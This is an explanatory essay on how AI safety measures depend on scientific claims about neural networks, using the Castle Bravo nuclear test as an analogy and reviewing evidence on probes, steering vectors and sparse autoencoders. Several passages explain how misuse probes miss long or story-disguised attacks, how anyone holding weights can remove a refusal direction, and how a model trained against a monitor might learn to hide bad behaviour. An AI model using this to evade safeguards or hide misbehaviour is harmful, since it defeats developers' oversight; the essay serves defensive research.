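# AI safety measures that hold up if the science of deep learning is wrong

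## How a safety measure comes to depend on a scientific claim

AI safety measures are methods developers use to try to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it. Many of these measures rest on claims about how neural networks work. The science behind such claims is young, and researchers can build very capable networks without being able to explain in much detail how they work. If a claim turns out to be false, a measure that depends on it may stop working, while other measures still work. Separating the two kinds of measure requires a definition of dependence, which can be tested on a well-documented case from nuclear testing.

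### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) gives the yield as 15 megatons and says planners had estimated 6. *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited atolls more than a hundred miles away, and the authorities evacuated over 230 people.

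Neither half of the usual explanation for why the device's yield and fallout both exceeded the plan holds up. That explanation blames a single mistake in physics, saying that the designers treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert when it in fact fed the explosion.

The designers knew too little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate at which fast neutrons turn it into tritium, a fusion fuel, at about a seventh of the modern value, though the estimate covered only one route for the reaction. But in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) used modern Los Alamos calculations and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the pre-test calculations, perhaps in the equations for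 how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be known.

The high yield did not cause the fallout disaster either. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had told the test's scientific leaders beforehand that 15 megatons was possible and that safety planning should allow for it. The task force based the protection of its own personnel on maximum yields, and the head of the scientific group kept aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

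The fallout forecast drew on a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, code-named Mike, after which searchers could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. One theory was that the rest had stayed trapped in the stratosphere, where it would disperse and decay before it came down. The forecasters therefore assumed that Bravo's dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide that reached only to the base of the stratosphere. As safety margins, they counted twelve hours of significant fallout where experience suggested six, included particles down to 70 micrometres where earlier studies had stopped at 100, and widened the danger sector from 10 to 15 degrees on each side.

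All of these margins assumed that the model was right about where the debris would come from. But a cloud about a hundred miles wide spread out at the bottom of the stratosphere and dropped coarse coral debris. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout began landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the design yield, and that the extra megatons "only exacerbated the situation".

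The planners had not accepted the trapping theory as proven, and officially they declined to rely on it. They refused, for instance, to relax the rule that high-altitude winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands. But their forecast still depended on the theory, because they left out anything falling from the stratosphere. They reckoned that, at the standard settling rate, it would take more than twelve hours to land and would be harmless by then.

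### Neural networks and how developers train them

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple fixed rule to the results and passes the new list to the next layer. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. A language model takes text, split into fragments called tokens and converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

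A layer's activation is the list of numbers the network computes at that layer while processing an input. Unlike the weights of a finished model, which stay fixed during use, activations vary with the input. Several safety measures therefore read activations directly to look for signs of what a network is doing with a particular request.

Training sets a network's weights. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from what the developer wants and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This procedure is called gradient descent. For a language model, the longest stage has traditionally been pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or takes actions, a scoring method rates them,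 and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A developer might use it to teach the model to refuse some requests, but anyone else who has the weights can also use it to change the model's behaviour.

All of these stages adjust the same weights, and none of them produces a description of how the model works. An engineer can inspect every weight in a model without learning how it stores a fact, or whether it will store that fact the same way after more training. Much of what researchers believe about these questions comes from experiments on particular models, whose results they then generalize to others.

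### A definition of dependence

Take a safety measure and say what would count as its failure over some period, for example that a request for help with a weapon gets through unnoticed within a year. Call that event F. Let A be a scientific claim. The measure depends on A to the extent that failure is more likely when A is false than when A is true, other things being equal: that is, to the extent that P(F given not-A) exceeds P(F given A). The overall chance of failure combines the two cases, each weighted by its probability:

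P(F) = P(F|A) P(A) + P(F|not-A) P(not-A)

When the gap is so wide that the falsity of A would make the measure fail, A is a load-bearing assumption.

The Bravo nuclear test shows why it is worth explicitly comparing how likely a failure is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Dangerous fallout on inhabited atolls was likely whether or not the yield was near 6 megatons, so the forecast hardly depended on the yield estimate. But the fallout was much more likely if dangerous debris could come down quickly from the stratosphere, so the forecast depended heavily on the claim that it would not. The most famous error, the crude treatment of lithium-7, was a real scientific mistake, but it had little bearing on either the yield or the fallout.

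Suppose a developer can protect a model with one of two measures. The first is a filter that works very well if a certain claim about neural networks is true. The second is a rule that a person must approve risky actions, which gives mediocre protection but barely depends on the claim.

| Measure | P(F given A) | P(F given not-A) | P(F) if P(A) = 0.9 | P(F) if P(A) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
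| Human approval | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

If claim A is true, the filter fails less than a third as often as the approval rule. But with a one-in-ten chance that A is false, the approval rule is already slightly safer overall, because about three quarters of the filter's total risk comes from the case where A is false. If confidence in A falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the filter's risk more than doubles, while the approval rule's risk barely changes. A measure's sensitivity to A equals its probability of failure if A is false minus its probability of failure if A is true, so each percentage point of confidence lost in A adds 0.58 of a percentage point to the filter's risk and 0.01 to the approval rule's.

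Ordinary testing does little to reveal this. A developer who tests the filter on today's model, in conditions where the claim happens to hold, gets a good estimate of the 0.02 but learns nothing about the 0.60. Developers usually have to estimate the 0.60 and P(A) by judgement, and people can disagree widely about both. The formula at least helps them identify what they disagree about. Two engineers may differ over whether a claim is true, or agree that it is doubtful but differ over how much would go wrong without it.

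### What happens when the claim is false

How a safety measure fails can matter as much to the people relying on it as how likely it is to fail. A working classification has four outcomes. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Its makers may assume that the property will appear in the activations in the same way after the next round of fine-tuning, and they may be wrong.

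If the claim is false, the probe may fail silently. Harmful requests score low and pass, but the probe still flags roughly its usual share of traffic, so the indicators that staff watch look normal. The probe may instead fail noticeably, say by flagging a third of all harmless requests, in which case somebody switches it off the same day and looks for a replacement. It may also fail partially, still catching harmful requests in English but missing them in other languages. (A yes-or-no event F can't represent partial failure, but the formula can use expected harm in place of probability and otherwise stay the same.) A false claim may also leave a safety measure unaffected. This can't happen with a probe that needed the claim, but it does with a rule that the model cannot send money until a person approves.

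The boundaries are not sharp, because whether a failure is silent depends partly on what people check. A weekly test with known harmful requests would make many silent failures noticeable. Silent failures are usually the worst, since people keep taking risks they would avoid if they knew the protection had gone. Bravo's fallout forecast failed silently for its first few hours. The winds were within normal forecasting error of the prediction, and the planners saw no sign of a problem in their own figures before the debris started to land.

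Claims also go wrong in different ways, which call for different precautions. A claim may never have been true, like the assumption that lithium-7 was inert. The only useful precaution against that is to gather better evidence before anyone builds on the claim.

A claim may also be true within limits that nobody has established. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a model of how debris spreads through a mushroom cloud, developed from small tests in Nevada. The model was adequate for devices fired on towers but wrong for a huge surface explosion, where the fireball takes in the ground beneath it. Several months before Bravo, other scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton surface shot to the yields expected in the Pacific, and their map showed the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area. The planners rightly had little confidence in that extrapolation. The corresponding precaution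 in AI is to write down the range of models and inputs over which someone has checked a claim, and to treat use outside that range as a new experiment.

A third possibility is that a claim is true when tested but becomes false because the model changes. This hardly arises in nuclear physics, since building a detector for lithium nuclei does not change them. Developers change a neural network whenever they train it further, and training can alter the very thing that a safety measure detects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, warns against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor rather than give it up. The claim that the monitor catches bad behaviour could then become false even though the monitor itself had not changed.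 Developers therefore need to recheck such a claim after every change to the model, however good the original evidence was.

### Measured regularities and their explanations

A safety measure can rely on an observation or on the theory that explains it. The two are often presented together and are easy to confuse. Bravo's yield was 15 megatons, and that figure stands even though the best-known explanation for it, which involved lithium, turned out to be wrong. The error didn't affect anyone who used only the figure, but it would have misled anyone who used the explanation to predict the yield of a different device.

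AI safety measures can also depend on either an observed regularity or an explanation of it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for help with making a pathogen, and it refuses 99 percent of them in testing. The training may have erased the dangerous knowledge, or the model may still have it and have learned to withhold it. For a chatbot on the company's own servers, with other safeguards around it, the observed refusal rate may be enough, since users mostly send requests like those in the test. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model again. If the knowledge is gone, they must put it back from scratch, but if the model was only withholding it, a little training may bring it out. The decision to publish therefore depends on which explanation is right, and the test results fit both equally well. In their own plan, Shah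 and colleagues list training a model to refuse and removing a capability as separate mitigations, and describe removal as technically elusive so far.

Regularities are not always safer to rely on than theory. After the two large tests of 1952, monitors had found only trace fallout outside the danger area, and a planner who ignored all theory and trusted that record would have been just as wrong about Bravo. The record covered only two tests, and the missing debris could have fallen on open sea, which nobody sampled systematically until a later test in the 1954 series. A regularity supports a measure only as far as the cases behind it resemble the case at hand, and judging the resemblance takes some theory. Distinguishing regularities from theory helps establish how much theory a measure needs, which is often less than its designers first assumed and sometimes much more.

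### How the question arose in AI safety

AI safety researchers first described the problem in terms of technology. In 2018, Gauthier's blog post on the "paradigmatic gap" compared safety work on current AI systems to nineteenth-century cities' efforts to deal with horse manure. The car made the manure problem irrelevant but brought exhaust fumes. Safety methods designed for today's machine learning might be just as irrelevant to whatever replaces it. Gauthier argued that if a basic assumption of the field might fail, a safety method should work with or without it.

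The post listed such assumptions, and Krakovna and Leike (2018), in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, gave each one two rough scores from 1 to 10, one for how heavily safety work relied on it and one for how likely it was to hold for general AI systems. The reliance score stands in for the gap between the two conditional probabilities above, and the likelihood score stands in for P(A). They judged that safety work relied heavily on reinforcement learning, broadly defined, and would have been very surprised if general AI did not use it. They thought much of the work on specifying good objectives did not need gradient-based learning. The only assumption they considered both heavily relied on and doubtful was that an AI system picks its actions from a discrete set of options. That assumption has held up fairly well so far, since language models choose each token from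 a fixed vocabulary.

Krakovna and Leike called the scores quick intuitive judgements, and the scores deserve no more weight than that. Their reply to the horse analogy has held up better. They argued that someone in the age of carriages could have invented brakes, stop lights or seat belts to deal with collisions, and all of these would have carried over to cars. The same person might also have worried needlessly about what high speed does to the human body. They thought preparing early was worth a few wasted worries of that sort.

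Later lists shifted from assumptions about the technology to assumptions about research methods. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, published in 2022 by the AI safety company Conjecture, named six assumptions that scientists and engineers normally make without noticing. One was that they can safely try something, fail and try again. Conjecture expected all six to break by default for very powerful AI, where a single failure might be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues take nearly the opposite position on trial and error, and say openly that they rely on it. Their plan assumes that capabilities will not leap suddenly in response to gradual increases in computing power and research effort, although progress may be very fast in calendar time. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of systems and catch flawed assumptions as they appear. If the assumption of gradual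 progress is false, developers lose much of their opportunity to catch the others.

These lists all deal with how people build and study AI systems. A probe depends on a much narrower claim about the form in which a trained network stores a concept.

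## The claim that networks represent concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts in a form that a weighted sum can recover. A typical probe for harmful requests works only if this is true of harmfulness. The probe takes an activation, which in the small language model Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, the activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the weights define a direction, and the total measures how far the point lies along that direction.

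In 2013, researchers studying networks that turn words into lists of numbers, called word vectors, noticed that "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a direction. But the pattern was inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one. It also counts 447 papers from 2025 that use the hypothesis by name, against 2 from 2022. A substantial share of this work cites the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

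### Versions of the hypothesis

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this claim. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, while in the strong version they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported, and later explained in a comment that this meant roughly that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples. Smith considered the strong version speculative because finding many features represented as directions does not show that the rest are too.

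The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. If someone finds a feature that is not linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose a claim that an experiment can refute, about one model M, one layer l, one feature f and one collection of inputs D. Write a(x) for the activation of M at layer l on input x, and y(x) for the correct value of the feature, such as 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and some constant b satisfy

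average over x in D of loss(W·a(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

The loss measures the error of each reading, and ε is the largest average error the experimenter will accept. If the loss is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one, then ε = 0.05 requires the probe to be right on at least 95 percent of the inputs.

A feature can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it. To show that the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the activation so that the feature takes a different value, then check that the model's output changes to match.

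Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found a further gap, between storing a feature linearly and being able to read it linearly. A network stores m features linearly if each activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

a(x) = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

A linear probe reads feature i if some vector uᵢ puts uᵢ·a(x) within ε of zᵢ. When there are more features than dimensions, each probe picks up some interference from the other features. If at most k features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to k, but linear probes need a number that grows roughly with k². A network can therefore have enough dimensions to store its features as directions but too few for linear probes to read them all accurately.

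The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a network stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). An accurate cat probe has weights (1, −1), which give 1 for cat and 0 for happy. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would raise the cat reading by 2 and lower the happy reading by 1. Adding (1, 0) would raise only the cat reading, by 1.

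### Evidence on whether features are linear

The best-known test case is a small language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried to recover the board position from the model's activations. Non-linear probes did so accurately, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes scored 62 to 75 percent with the black and white labels and reached 99 percent with the new ones.

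A black piece is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn, so a piece is black when the statements "this piece is mine" and "it is black's turn" are both true or both false. No weighted sum of those two facts can compute whether they agree, though a small non-linear network can. A linear probe may therefore perform poorly only because the experimenter chose the wrong description of the feature. This helps the hypothesis, but it is a problem for a safety team, which wants to detect a particular property and may find that the network stores only a related one linearly.

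Nanda and colleagues could also control the Othello model's moves by adding vectors to its activations, so the model was using the board it stored. Not every network uses the information it stores. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment on smaller models and found that a one-layer model stored the board linearly but did not use it to choose moves, while a four-layer model did.

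Other results show limits to linear storage. Lee and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time while updating a running memory. These networks stored a token's position as a distance from the centre, like the layers of an onion, rather than in any single direction. The survey also describes a study by Merullo and colleagues of relations between words in two language models. A linear formula could map a country to its capital in these models, but not a company to its chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. The formula tended to work for pairs that often appear together in the training data and to fail for rare ones. If harmful content follows the same pattern, linear tools would work worst on obscure hazards, but Merullo and colleagues did not test that.

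Theory does not settle the matter either, because the mathematical arguments that training should produce linear features cover only a network's final layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear features near the middle, where developers also tend to put probes and steering vectors, and nobody has fully explained the mismatch.

### Seven days on a circle

The most instructive exception is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k sits at

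(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

To see whether models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 possible questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as swapping in the whole activation from a question about that day.

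A linear detector can pick out the weekend from these seven points, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can separate them from the other five days. Along the direction midway between the two, both score 0.90 and the next highest days, Friday and Monday, score 0.22, so any threshold between those two values works.

A straight line cannot separate alternate days (Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday) from the rest, because it crosses the circle at no more than two points and so leaves an unbroken run of days on each side. The best line gets only five of the seven days right. A developer who saw that score, 71 percent, might conclude that the model represents the days only vaguely, when it stores them exactly.

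Steering fares worse, because no single vector turns each day into the next when added to it. Adding such a vector seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so the vector would have to be zero. If one takes the nearest day to each sum, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday also turns Tuesday into Wednesday and Sunday into Monday. But it leaves Wednesday and Thursday where they are, and it moves Friday back to Thursday and Saturday back to Friday. The average effect over the week is small and in the right direction, so someone who checked only the average would miss the two days that move backward.

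Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and if the seven days also differ outside the plane of the circle, a linear probe may be able to separate alternate days. Extra dimensions don't help the steering vector, because adding the same nonzero vector seven times never leads back to the starting day, in any number of dimensions. A rotation by a seventh of a turn would move each day to the next, as would a different vector for each starting day.

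How much the circle counts against the hypothesis depends on how "linear" is defined. Engels and colleagues point out that the circle lies in a flat plane, so two weighted sums recover the position exactly. The days are still linear in that broader sense, but they don't fit the assumption that each concept has one direction. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) narrowed the exception further, finding that in Llama 3.1 8B the days act more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. Moving an early-layer activation steadily round the ring changed the model's behaviour little near each day and rapidly between days.

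Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days on the ring represent times of day. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has a usable direction, but it is not the direction from one day to the next, as the ring would suggest. The study leaves open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way as days, which are naturally discrete.

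### Probes that detect misuse

The hypothesis matters most commercially for probes, because they are cheap to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing, while having a second language model check every request can double the cost of serving it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

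They trained the probes only on short, labelled prompts, using activations from a middle layer. They set each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. The tests, unlike the training data, included attacks hidden in very long prompts, with a harmful request placed before, after or among whole repositories of code.

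The simplest probe takes a weighted sum at every token and averages the results over the prompt. It missed 99 percent of the long attacks because, after averaging, a 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes less than a thousandth of the final score. The table compares this probe with three others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
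|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The probe in the second row also takes a weighted sum at each token, but it keeps the highest value of a running average instead of averaging the whole prompt. It caught nearly all the long attacks, so the linear reading had picked them up and averaging over the whole prompt had hidden them. But it also raised false alarms on about one in seven long harmless prompts, far too many for a public service.

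The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the rest of a long prompt still outweighed the attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it is not linear. It then takes a weighted average like the attention probe's within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

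The best results came from a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by this work in Gemini. They are not a complete defence. The selected probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

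None of this requires the strong hypothesis. A linear misuse probe requires only that the feature be linearly readable at a particular layer of a particular model, on the inputs the probe is used on. The model doesn't have to use the feature. The selected probe requires even less, only that a small network can read the feature. If the relevant requirement isn't met on the developer's own test data, the probe scores badly and the developer finds out before deploying it. But the requirement may be met on the test data and not on some new kind of input. If Google had deployed the averaged linear probe after testing it only on short prompts, the probe would have failed on long ones without warning.

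### Steering vectors and edits to refusal

A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more honest. Unlike a probe, it works only if the model uses the feature and the change in activations from one behaviour to the other points in much the same direction for every input.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how often this holds, using 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. One was a preference for ten dollars now over a hundred dollars next week. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions, filled in first the answer that shows the behaviour and then the opposite one, and subtracted one activation from the other. The steering vector is the average of the 250 differences. (Applied to "turn each day into the next" on the circle, this recipe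 would average seven steps that cancel out, and produce no vector at all.)

Steering worked best for behaviours where the 250 differences pointed in similar directions and the two sets of activations lay well apart along the vector. Where the differences scattered, the effect was weaker and the vector shifted the model's answers the wrong way on more of the test questions. Braun attributes this to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. Other causes are possible, because the evidence is a correlation across multiple-choice questions in one older model, but developers can check for both properties before they rely on a vector. When the claim behind a steering vector is false, steering will probably still look good on average but give some users the opposite of what the developer intended.

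Even a steering vector that works may not work for the assumed reason. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) built steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, using four methods at five layers. Shukla then broke the vectors down using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many separate features. The feature for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. The vectors that changed behaviour most were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Perhaps the vectors act through something other than the concept, or the autoencoder's features represent the concept poorly. Either way, a developer who adds an "honesty" vector and sees more honest answers has shown that it works on the inputs tested, but has little reason to expect it to work on very different ones.

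Researchers can sometimes detect a concept in a model without being able to correct the model's behavior by steering along that concept's direction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters to detect when a model was about to give a false answer to a trivia question. The probes did better than chance in the larger models. Roy and colleagues then steered each model along the direction separating true answers from false ones, at six strengths, and corrected no answers.

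That result is less damning than it sounds, because the steering experiment covered only one layer and one position, and no direction for "truth" could supply a fact the model had never learned. On Pythia 6.9B, the probe also detected errors less well than a simpler measure, the probability the model gave to its own answer. The probe had an AUC of 0.66, against 0.76 for the probability. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probe's one advantage was that it could flag a likely error before the model had written anything.

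Refusal is a feature that both defenders and attackers can steer. Braun cites work by Arditi and colleagues that found it stored as a direction, and Lee and colleagues describe a study in which probing and steering for refusal and five other traits worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. A developer can add the refusal direction to make a model refuse more. Anyone who has the weights can remove it to make the model refuse less, by replacing each activation a with

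a − (r·a)r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

Removing a model's refusal direction stops it from refusing only if refusal runs through that one direction. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Removing Monday's direction leaves each day with only its second coordinate, but those seven numbers all differ, so later layers could still tell the days apart. If refusal in some model is spread out like this, the attacker's simplest edit fails. The developer's edit also becomes less reliable, since it may strengthen refusal of some dangerous requests and leave others unchanged. A company that publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that refusal runs through one direction when it considers attacks, but allow that it may not when it considers its own edits.

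### Lists of every feature

The safety measure that depends on the strong hypothesis is a proposal to list all of a model's features and check each one. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of vectors, sometimes millions of them, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few. People then label each entry by looking at the text that activates it most. Smith traces the proposal to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that popularized the linear representation hypothesis in its current form.

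Such a list is complete only if the model represents everything that matters as directions, and it is useful only if each entry also has a single meaning that people can understand. Smith doubts that either condition holds. A chess program may move knights legally without storing the rule anywhere, because many small circuits together produce the legal moves. An entry may also stand for an intermediate step in a calculation, such as a counter, which people can't understand if they see only the text that activates it.

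Making the dictionary bigger doesn't solve this. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A large enough autoencoder can instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". The longer list obscures the fact that the model stores colour and shape separately. At the extreme, the autoencoder could learn one entry for every example in its training data.

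The circle of days shows how an inspector can be misled. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using several entries at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar entries instead of two coordinates. Engels and colleagues found the circle with sparse autoencoders, but only after grouping entries that pointed in similar directions. Someone checking entries one at a time would see labels such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" but miss the circle that lets the model count forward through the week.

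If the strong hypothesis is false, the model may hold something dangerous in a form that the list leaves out, and the list would look just as thorough. This applies even to a list of 34 million labelled entries, the size of one that Anthropic produced. A separate problem is that a second autoencoder might not produce the same list. Sparse autoencoders can still find particular worrying features, and that use needs only the weak version of the hypothesis. In a later review of the essay, Smith judged that its argument had been right and had anticipated a move away from the strong version.

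### How far a local check goes

Developers who use probes have a good reply to most of these worries. They need only one feature to be linear, and they have tested that one. This reply is correct, though limited, and the Gemini work supports it. The figures in the table above would not change even if half of all features were proved to be non-linear.

But the test covers only the inputs D that the developer ran it on, and attackers can choose inputs outside D. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which detectors of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC, on a scale of 100, when researchers tested them on datasets left out of training. It also cites probes that scored above 98 percent on familiar data by learning trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions. Such a probe finds a linear feature, but the feature is the presence of certain words.

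David and Fomin's experiments suggest a partial remedy. They tested probes on attack datasets left out of training, in three families of models, and added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify that message. This raised AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking for meaningless labels, A or B, raised AUC as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so they do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

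Local validation also gives more reason to trust a probe when it flags a request than when it doesn't. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful and a probe flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. If it catches 90 percent of harmful requests, a request it lets through has about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. If a new style of attack cuts the catch rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to 0.9 percent, close to the 1 percent average, so a low score carries almost no information. Staff would see similar low scores in both cases. A flagged request is still about nine times as likely as average to be harmful, and staff can read it to check.

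This matters most when a low score is used as evidence of safety, for example when a developer concludes that a model is not deceiving anyone because a deception probe gives a low score. To measure how often the probe misses deception, the developer needs known examples of the model deceiving people. There may be no known examples of deliberate, well-hidden deception, in which case the developer has to stage them and D consists of staged deception. The local test can't show whether real deception would look the same in the activations.

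A local check also cannot cover a property that nobody thought to look for. A validated cyberattack probe gives no information about whether the model will help with fraud, and each additional probe covers only one more property. To conclude that nothing else in the model is dangerous, a developer would need a complete and readable list of its features, which means relying on the strong hypothesis.

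## The claim that learned features stay the same

A list of features or a trained probe describes one model at one moment, but developers want to keep using it as the model changes. This assumes the features are stable, which can mean two things. The first is that a researcher who repeats the analysis on the same model will find the same features. The second is that a feature will still be where the researcher found it after further training. Either can be true without the other. Sparse autoencoders may produce different lists of features from an unchanged model, and a probe that comes out the same every time it is trained may stop working after the model's next update.

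### Whether a second run finds the same features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Features come out in no particular order, so they had to match the features of one autoencoder to those of another before comparing them. Each feature has one vector that detects it in an activation and another that the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds the activation. For each kind of vector separately, Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one so that the paired vectors were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times and the two vectors in each pair pointed within about 45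 degrees of each other.

By that standard, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 percent. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of features unique to one of them, but with nine on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

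Some features that only one of the two autoencoders learned were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had nothing close to it. Any single training run therefore misses some features that people could have understood. Larger autoencoders had a smaller share of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder learns are "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than an inventory of what the model uses.

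Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring findings in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half the features turned up in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. These results look better than the 30 percent figure partly because the model and the autoencoders were smaller and the test compared only one of the two vectors. The unstable tenth of features had little effect. Removing some of the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

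Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Each run divides that subspace up differently, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes. To check that this could happen, they made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

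Their result is less comforting for safety than for interpretability in general, because they measured a feature's importance by its average effect on ordinary text. The unstable features were active in that text less than half as often as the stable ones. A feature for designing pathogens would also be rare there and have little average effect, so the test can't distinguish it from a feature for a word fragment.

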